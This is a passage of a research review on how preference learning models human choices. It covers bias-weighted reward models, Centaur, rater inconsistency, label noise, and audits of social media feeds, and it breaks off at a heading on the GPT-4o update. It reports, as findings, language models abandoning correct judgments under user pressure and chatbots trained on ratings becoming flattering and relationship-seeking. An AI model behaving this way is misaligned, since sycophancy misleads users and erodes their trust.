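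Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people in a grid game with slippery controls. Fitting β helped the learner interpret their demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Calibrating β for dessert this way would be difficult, because a diner told to order as if they wanted fruit may not feel the usual temptation to eat cake.

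### Lowering β for suspect judgments

These studies appeared between 2019 and 2023 and used small grids, games and driving simulations. In May 2026, Horter and colleagues applied a related idea to language models, using a separate β for every comparison. An AI judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The method then sets

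β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With the settings for the larger dataset, θ = 0.4 and k = 30, β is almost a step function, falling from 0.998 at D = 0.2 to 0.002 at D = 0.6.

The reward model then learns from the usual Boltzmann formula with these values of β. A comparison with β close to zero has little influence on training, because the formula treats the choice as almost random. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the fitted model scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. If the judge gives each biased choice D = 0.6 and the correct one D = 0.2, the model scores the correct answer 5.6 higher.

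Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 on 29. No human raters took part. The researchers simulated them by marking the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the correct one. They then used these labels to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, and measured how often it gave the correct answer:

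| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Trained with an adjusted β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The BRU test used only 21 questions, too few to establish that the adjusted model beat the untrained one. On CogBias, the improvement was clear, and it persisted when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one. Changing the fixed β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made almost no difference, because no single β can reverse the order of the rewards.

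The benefit of adjusting β depends mostly on how accurately the judge recognises biases. For the 21 biases in CogBias that it recognised with over 85% accuracy, adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The judge also has to assess the rater's choice, not just the question. When β depended only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias, the model scored 9.4% on BRU, no better than with a fixed β, because such a question lowers β equally for raters who fall for the bias and those who avoid it.

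Lowering β gives a biased choice less weight, but it doesn't reveal what the person wanted. However low β is, as long as it stays positive, a diner who eats cake every evening still appears to prefer cake.

If the diner eats cake on 70% of evenings and the judge flags every cake choice, the calculation puts fruit ahead by almost 6. But that figure depends heavily on k, θ and the judge's estimates, and it would be the same for someone who loves cake and never regrets it. CogBias and BRU avoid this problem because they have reference answers for the judge to approximate, whereas the right dessert depends on the diner.

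The method also discards information. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the right model of a bias can learn a lot from a biased choice. A hyperbolic model can use the cake evenings to estimate how much the diner likes cake, while the β method mostly ignores them.

### Predicting the choices of many people

Some researchers rely less on theories of bias and more on models trained on large records of human choices. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes a 2021 study in which Peterson and colleagues trained several neural networks to predict choices between gambles, constraining some of them to follow psychological theories. A network constrained to follow a version of prospect theory predicted as well as an unconstrained one. In this version, people are more sensitive to losses than to gains and misjudge probabilities,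 and both effects depend on the context. When a theory's assumptions match what an unconstrained network would learn, the theory can reach the same accuracy with less data.

Finding such a theory may be very hard, even for someone who already has an accurate predictor. Reichman and colleagues give the example of a buyer who accepts a car if it has enough of the features that matter to them. A computer can efficiently find decimal feature weights that predict the buyer's choices, but finding a simple list of which features matter is believed to be intractable in general. With ten features, a computer can check all 1,024 possible lists, but each extra feature doubles the number of lists.

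The best-known large model of human choice is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. For people outside its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice they made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models. It also predicted choices in some new experiments, including one with three options, though the closest training examples had only two.

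Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, when the better machine changes. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch if it played by itself.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. They gave it two machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time and swapped the odds after 50 rounds. In some runs Centaur never changed machines. The original Llama model was worse at predicting choices in this task, but it adapted more like the standard learning model they used for comparison.

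The two teams' results conflict on a second task. People usually explore more when they have many choices left, because they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people when it played by itself. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The teams used different measures, so they may partly disagree about what counts as playing like a person.

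Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and would probably fit any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions what Centaur's performance implies about human thought. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found considerable differences between Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and those of people.

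Centaur may still be useful as a simulator. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants in each of a series of new experiments, and AI agents developed theories to explain the results. The study then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and reports that they can generalize to humans.

A more basic problem for preference learning is that Centaur predicts choices but does not estimate what anyone wants. One could try to infer wants with Centaur by describing a possible want in the prompt, reading off the probability of the person's actual choices, and applying Bayes' rule. This would require Centaur to respond correctly to changes in the prompt, but Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, consider understanding instructions its fundamental limitation. The method would also need to work for wants such as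 fitness, which are very different from wanting to collect points in an experiment.

### Learning one person's rules

A detailed model can also be small. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) learned separate rules for each person who judged which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their model converts each fact about a patient into a score, which may involve a threshold or depend on another fact. It then adds up each patient's scores and compares the two totals, usually with the Boltzmann formula.

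In two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, the model predicted 90% of choices. Logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight, predicted 90% and 89%. The extra detail added almost nothing to accuracy, but it showed more clearly how people seemed to decide. For one participant, the model captured two patterns that logistic regression missed. The participant treated having any dependents as important but cared much less about how many there were, and considered the years of life a transplant would add only when a patient had no dependents.

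It is still unclear whether this participant thinks one dependent matters about as much as three or was simplifying a tiring task. An AI system should probably copy the rule in the first case and correct it in the second, but the participant's choices would be the same in both. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge a related uncertainty about whether to match the process people actually use or an idealised version of it. Their model also gives each patient a single total in a given context, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences like the one regret produced in the horse race.

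### What detail costs

Even when a detailed model is correct, it may need far more data than a simple one. The hyperbolic diner takes cake on 70% of evenings but only 36% of the time when ordering a day ahead. At β = 1, this is a shift of 1.4 in the apparent value of cake. With five choices of each kind, the standard error of the shift is roughly 1.35, so a designer could easily miss it. With fifty of each, the standard error falls to about 0.43 and the shift is fairly clear. A single Boltzmann model fitted to all 100 choices has less to estimate, but it would wrongly imply that the diner slightly prefers cake.

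| Human model | Parameters besides the reward | Data needed per person | Computing cost | What it represents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, fixed β | One, set in advance | A handful of choices | Low | Random slips | Treats a repeated impulse as a want |
| Boltzmann, fitted β | One for each type of feedback | About 20 practice answers with known goals | Low | How reliable the person is | Can't correct a consistent lean towards one option |
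| Boltzmann, β adjusted by an AI judge | k and θ, plus the judge | None beyond the usual comparisons | About 36 hours on two processors, including language model training | Which choices look biased | Depends on the judge and discounts biased choices without explaining them |
| Hyperbolic discounting | k, β, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated | Choices at several delays, perhaps 100 | Moderate, since the system must plan for each possible reward | Preference reversals | Misses cues and moods, and can mislead if the bias is different |
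| Two systems in conflict | Cost of self-control, two discount factors and a second reward function | Many choices, including some far from temptation | High, with a new planning problem for each guess | Urges that the person resists or gives in to | Infers the wrong wants if it misjudges how System 1 plans |
| Neural network planner | The network's weights | Thousands of demonstrations, pooled across similar agents | High | Any bias that is consistent across tasks | Can predict well with useless rewards |
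| Individual decision rules | A scoring rule for each fact | Many comparisons by the same person | Low to moderate | Thresholds and other shortcuts | Can't distinguish a shortcut from a value |
| Centaur | About 100 million added to a 70-billion-parameter model | None for a new person, after training on 10.7 million choices by others | About five days on one processor | Patterns in people's choices | Gives no estimate of what the person wants |

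## Experiments with people who choose, judge and label

Researchers studying real people usually can't compare an inferred reward with the true one, so they test narrower questions, such as whether observers explain a stranger's behaviour the way a program does, or whether people give the same rating twice. The results are good evidence that people's answers are less consistent than preference learning assumes, but much weaker evidence about why.

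### Guessing what a stranger wants

Evans and colleagues compared their inference program, which allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, with people who interpreted the same behaviour. The behaviour was a walker's route on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one episode, a walker takes the shortest route towards the cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. In another, a walker takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and eats at the cafe.

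The program can infer from the short walk that, unless the walker is very erratic, they want the cafe more than the donut, because they set out towards it. But they can't want it much more, or they would have kept walking. Evans and colleagues then gave the program three episodes in which one walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. The program put the probability that the walker prefers the cafe at 59%, and this figure rises if it expects less random error from the start. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the walker prefers donuts and treated the cafe trip as a mistake.

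The first of three experiments tested whether people would reason the same way. In it, 120 participants rated possible explanations of one of the two walks. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker on the short route had given in to temptation and that the walker on the long route had avoided it. But participants had already seen two episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe, so they only had to explain the behaviour, not work out the preference.

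In the second experiment, another 31 people explained the short walk in their own words without this help, and 40 explained the long one. Temptation now ranked below more ordinary explanations, such as that the walker liked the second donut shop better, or had set out for noodles and found the noodle shop closed. The program's top three kinds of explanation matched the people's.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals and one cafe meal, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the cafe. The program's 59% is close to this, but it measures confidence rather than the share of people who gave an answer. If every observer had been 59% sure of the cafe and had to pick one answer, all would have picked the cafe. With only 50 people giving one answer each, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points (the paper gives 7), so opinion may have been evenly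 split. Evans and colleagues find little support for the idea that people assume the most frequent choice is the most valued one, yet 46% of these observers gave the answer that this idea predicts.

Even perfect agreement between the observers and the program would not establish what the walker wanted. The walker was a figure on a map, and with a real person the observers and the program could make the same mistake. For example, someone who sees a colleague walk into a donut shop may assume the colleague is giving in to temptation, when the colleague is buying breakfast for the office. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgment among their priorities for further work.

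### Impulsive drivers

Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, applied IRL to people whose impulsiveness they had measured separately. Forty-seven students at a university in Seoul filled in an impulsiveness questionnaire, then drove a simulated car along a busy highway. They earned points faster at higher speeds, but a crash lost them 200 points and ended the run.

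The researchers fitted a separate reward function to each driver. The function gave a value to every combination of the car's speed, its lane, and the positions and speeds of other cars. Simulated drivers following these reward functions predicted the person's action 64% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible actions.

For people who described themselves as more impulsive, the fitted functions gave higher rewards to driving at top speed close behind another car. The functions also gave higher rewards to the second or two before the driver changed lanes to overtake (correlation 0.46). Lee and colleagues conclude that impulsive people attach high subjective reward to risky or irrational situations.

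Impulsive drivers may enjoy near misses, in which case the reward function describes something they want. Or they may want a high score, as instructed, but pull out before checking the gap. IRL would assign similar rewards in both cases, and in the second it would record an impulse as a want, as in the cake example.

The second reading fits the scores somewhat better, since the more impulsive drivers earned fewer points (correlation −0.46) in a game about earning points. But a driver who enjoys risk might gladly give up points for it. The difference would matter a great deal if a driving assistant used these reward functions. Closing in on the car ahead at full speed would please one driver and frighten the other. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the inferred rewards are the ones people experience, and suggest comparing them with brain activity. It would be cheaper to show drivers a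 replay and ask which overtakes they would make again, although that means trusting hindsight.

The statistical link with risk is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers divided speed and distance into 121 combinations and found a correlation with impulsiveness in four of them. Chance alone would produce about two correlations that strong. The four include driving fairly slowly with a clear road ahead, which is not reckless. A selection of inferred rewards predicted the questionnaire scores well (correlation 0.72, against 0.48 for simple measures such as points and crashes), but the researchers had selected those rewards because they correlated with the same people's scores.

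The study's negative result may be more useful to designers. The students also took a standard test of how steeply they discount delayed rewards, and their discount rate (k in the hyperbolic model) had almost no correlation with their self-reported impulsiveness (0.01). A sample of 47 could miss a modest relationship, but a designer who measured k in these students would have learned little about how impulsive they considered themselves.

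### Choices that people don't recognise

People who label text for RLHF are usually assumed to be reporting preferences they really have. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty online workers each picked the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better, but in four of those ten he secretly showed the answer they had rejected.

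The workers objected in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed or at least unreported. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate. One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the rejected answer in place of their choice. The rejected answer wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, but the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

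It would be a mistake to conclude that 91% of the choices expressed no preference. Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

| What the worker wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

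The workers clearly adopted the swapped answer in about a fifth of cases, and in a third they still seemed to remember what they had liked about the original. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of them may have noticed at the time and not bothered to complain.

A labelling platform also records the choice before anyone could swap it, so failing to notice a swap doesn't make the recorded label wrong. Testing whether the choices themselves were stable would require showing people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work. But the experiment does undermine the idea of checking labels by asking raters to explain them. A designer who asks "why did you pick this one?" to separate impulses from considered judgments might get a fluent answer that has nothing to do with the choice.

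Replacing the raters with AI judges may not help. Wu gave 15 language models a similar test, and nine almost always detected a false claim that they had chosen the other answer. But when a user pressed the models to reconsider a choice, most gave in. The median rate of giving in was 91% across the 13 models with a clean test.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the preferred answer higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller of two models, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The average gap between the two answers' scores shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and for the larger, when about 33% were.

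The Boltzmann formula explains most of this. If 80% of raters choose answer A over answer B, the fitted score gap is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If we reverse a random 20% of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and the gap falls by nearly half, to ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75. A still ranks first, so a test that checks only the ranking would miss the change.

A smaller gap leaves more room for irrelevant features to influence the scores. Wu found that as the labels got worse, the smaller model relied more on the length of an answer. Wu also used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, because such labels contain no information. But the corrupted model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

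The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps between options nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, but this test is harsher than real life because it reversed all of them, and a rater who guesses still gets about half right. Errors from guessing also average out, unlike a bias that tired raters share.

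### The same question twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether preferences are stable by having ten people compare the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. People were more likely to choose the same answer again if they had first called it "much better". Choices first rated "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of later tests. The Boltzmann model predicts roughly this pattern, since people should often reverse their choice when the difference in reward is small.

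Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of these reversals may occur because there is no preference to measure. They draw on two ideas from the social sciences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. In a 1964 study of political opinion, Philip Converse found that on several issues people's answers changed almost at random when he asked again later. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people react differently to a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate than to the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate.

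Non-attitudes do fairly little harm to a reward model if they are random, because they pull the estimated gap between two answers towards zero. Constructed preferences, however, can change which answer wins. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a neutral answer to a political question when they are thinking about fairness, but only 30% do when they are thinking about helpfulness. If the instructions make 80% of them think about fairness and the rest about helpfulness, the neutral answer wins with 62% of the votes. With the same raters and answers, instructions that reverse those proportions would make it lose with 38%.

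Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in existing data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people who talked to chatbots, often about controversial subjects. People rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the score from 1 to 100 behind it (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Some people happened to rate the same answer to the same message more than once. One of them rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

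The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

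Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are interpretations. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, mainly because they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. But someone might reasonably dislike a greeting for sounding fake, or rate it low because a warmer one appeared alongside it. The 44 cases also include only inconsistent ratings, so we can't use them to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

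### Harm ratings and the 18.6% figure

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of requests with similar meanings. For three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

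Such a person may be reacting to wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe. But the two requests may also suggest different intentions, because raising a reactor's power output can sound like an engineer's goal. Raters scored the power request 15 points lower on average, while the average scores within each of the other two pairs were almost identical.

The study is best known for reporting that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. That figure appears to add two separate results. According to the paper's appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and keeping only the less consistent half reversed another 11. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of five raters, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so some verdicts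 would probably change with any change of raters.

The way the study measures inconsistency here is a more serious problem. It divides how much a person's ratings vary among different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, by how much they vary among random sets of requests. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 90 can therefore look consistent. Someone who gives 20 to a question about avoiding risks and 90 to a request for methods looks inconsistent, though this person may have read the requests more carefully.

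The "inconsistent" raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, possibly because they distinguished mild requests from dangerous ones and gave the mild ones low scores. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. The reactor example is better evidence of unstable judgment than the 18.6% figure.

### Other explanations for unstable labels

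Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain their results, because the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and vary with wording and subject. In response to the objection that a more detailed model of rating errors could account for the problem, they accept that such models exist but argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in commercial training data, or whether filtering the ratings would produce better reward models.

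Some judgments are much more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. These ratings measured similarity rather than preference, but they suggest that online raters can be fairly consistent when the question is clear enough.

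Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues measured impulse or emotion directly. They did not record anyone's mood, and the raters were not choosing between a pleasure now and a benefit later. The person who rated a greeting 10 may have been annoyed by the previous answer, but may equally have been careless. Unstable labels are evidence that ratings can change for reasons the usual human model leaves out. Mood is one plausible reason, but the labels don't show that raters are impulsive.

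Kirk and colleagues come closer to examining the conflict between immediate and later preferences. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the chatbots trained on PRISM ratings, but this training had also made the chatbots more flattering and more likely to seek a personal relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward these traits in a short test and be worse off in the long run. This would closely parallel the cake eater, but the experiment lasted only about 52 minutes, so it can't show whether anyone regrets the flattery later.

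Their experiment also tested whether learning each person's preferences separately helps. A chatbot adapted to the individual's own earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings together. People may mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or a few dozen ratings by one person, some as unstable as the ones for "Hello", may be too noisy to learn much from.

### Changing how people answer

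In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer so that their judgments would fit a human model, rather than improving a poor model as designers usually do. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

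The usual model in RLHF assumes that people prefer the path with the higher total reward. An alternative assumes that they prefer the path with less "regret", which here means the calculated shortfall from the best possible play, not an emotion. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. Path A makes three moves away from it and collects a coin, for a total of −2. Path B makes three moves towards it, for a total of −3. The usual model with β = 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. But A leaves the vehicle 13 moves from its destination and B leaves it seven moves away, so A leads to a final score of 35 and B to 40. If 40 is the best possible score, A has a regret of 5 and B has none, and the regret model predicts that fewer than 1% will prefer A.

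People's answers were closer to the regret model than to the usual model, even without special instructions. In a game like this, people seem to judge a path partly by where it leads, which the usual model ignores. The two models are harder to tell apart when someone judges a single chatbot answer, because there are no later steps to consider.

The researchers tried three ways of influencing the answers. They displayed each path's total reward or regret, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question. The baseline question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by total reward, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

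| Method | Intended model | People in the influenced group | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Total reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the numbers | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Total reward | 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
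| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Total reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 | No clear change | Yes |

Displaying the numbers worked well but isn't practical, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the rewards. Training is more realistic, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not keep doing so in a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculation tired them out. The groups for training and rewording were also very small. In another test, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging moved people significantly towards the regret model instead.

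Training people to judge by total reward made their answers fit the model better but made the learned rewards worse. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem with the total-reward model. A designer who checked only the fit would have counted the training as a success.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. The distinction is clear in their game, since they taught everyone the rewards beforehand and could check what the system recovered. It is less clear for someone's own wants. The cake eater would probably say cake if asked which dessert has the better immediate outcome, and fruit if asked which reflects better decision-making. Either question could produce consistent answers that fit a simple model very well, but the designer's choice of question would determine which of the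 person's two preferences was recorded.

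## Evidence from systems in use

Live products mostly record what people do in the moment, such as which posts they linger on and which chatbot answers they give a thumbs-up, and use those records to decide what to show or say next. They seldom ask people which option reflects better decision-making. How well this approach serves people depends on how often their choices in the moment differ from what they want at other times.

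Social media and chatbots have so many users that even a rare mistake affects many people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that over 5 billion people use social media, for an average of more than two hours a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in the spring of 2025, and by September 2026 the company was reporting 1.2 billion. A chatbot's mistake about what 1% of those users want would affect 12 million people.

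### Limits and payments

The most direct evidence that people use social media more than they want to comes from a 2020 field experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits. New limits took effect the next day, so people had to choose them in advance, and most could not override them immediately.

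Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Access to the limit-setting feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who always scrolled as much as they had planned would have little reason to pay for it.

The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted. Their use was still down by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that, so some of today's use comes from habits that earlier use created.

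Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The experiment directly measured only the first 22 minutes of that reduction. The rest is the further drop the model predicted as habits weakened, which depends on assumptions such as habits fading at a constant rate. Most alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger effect.

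The average also hides large differences between people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feed designed as if people wanted every minute they spent on it would be nearly right for the first group but badly wrong for the second.

People can use something too much and still be better off for having it. The researchers value the loss from overuse at about $80 per person a year, or $20 billion across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion in benefits. The people paid to cut back reported slightly higher well-being (0.09 standard deviations). They found it easier to concentrate, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

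The participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common. Its main limitation for preference learning is that it didn't vary the feeds, so it can't show how much of the 31% is due to ranking algorithms and how much to carrying a phone all day.

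### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown to each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

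The table compares the algorithm's choices with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also selected more tweets that attacked the other political side, which left readers feeling worse about that side. Overall, users wanted its tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement gives people a feed they dislike. The clearest problem was in politics, where the algorithm picked angrier tweets that users wanted less than the most recent ones. In Twitter's internal experiments, the same kind of ranking had made people spend more time on the platform.

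Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each user had rated highest. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's ranking, but most of the hostility it removed was aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that also challenges them less. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without attacks on the other side reduced hostility much further and did not increase the number of tweets from the reader's own side.

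Nobody used the simulated feed, and its tweets score well on stated preference because they were chosen that way, so we don't know whether people would have been happier with it. The audit also captured each feed at only one moment. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. The finding about anger seems to have lasted, since Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports a later study with a similar result for X (formerly Twitter).

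### Training on hurried choices

If hasty choices are the source of the problem, algorithms trained on hastier choices should make worse mistakes. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* for one kind of mistake, bias in favour of people from one's own group.

In the first experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. The unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and the hurried ones were 3.1 points more likely. If the two estimates are about equally precise, the difference has a standard error of roughly 1.1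 points, so chance could explain it. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, neither condition produced a clear bias.

Agan and colleagues then trained one recommendation program on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. In the first experiment, the program trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the program trained on unhurried choices. In the second experiment, the gap was 3.3 places for the hurried program and 1.9 for the unhurried one, even though the choices themselves showed no clear bias.

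Ranking can greatly enlarge a small bias. Suppose people click on 20% of posts by their own group and 19% of other posts. If a program ranks posts by the predicted chance of a click, using only the author's group, it will put every post by the user's own group first. It is still puzzling that, in the second experiment, the hurried choices were slightly less biased than the unhurried ones (0.5 points against 0.8) but produced the more biased program. The difference between the two programs may be partly noise.

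The researchers also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts by friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey, users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The researchers asked 662 Americans to rate posts near the top of their feeds. Among posts that a user rated equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. Among 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. The friend suggestions showed no clear bias in either country, although the Indian sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.8 places.

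This is the pattern one would expect if hasty behaviour makes algorithms more biased, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways. For example, Facebook may favour posts by close friends, who may more often be of the user's own race, though the bias remained when the researchers excluded family members. The researchers also measured preferences differently for the two algorithms. They asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend.

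In a smaller group of 104 users, friends of the user's own race had written 45% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 60% of the last ten the user had reacted to. Facebook's selection falls between the stated preferences and the behaviour, as it would if the algorithm had learned partly from the reactions. But people can react only to posts they see, so Facebook's selection probably also influenced the reactions.

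### The GPT-4o update

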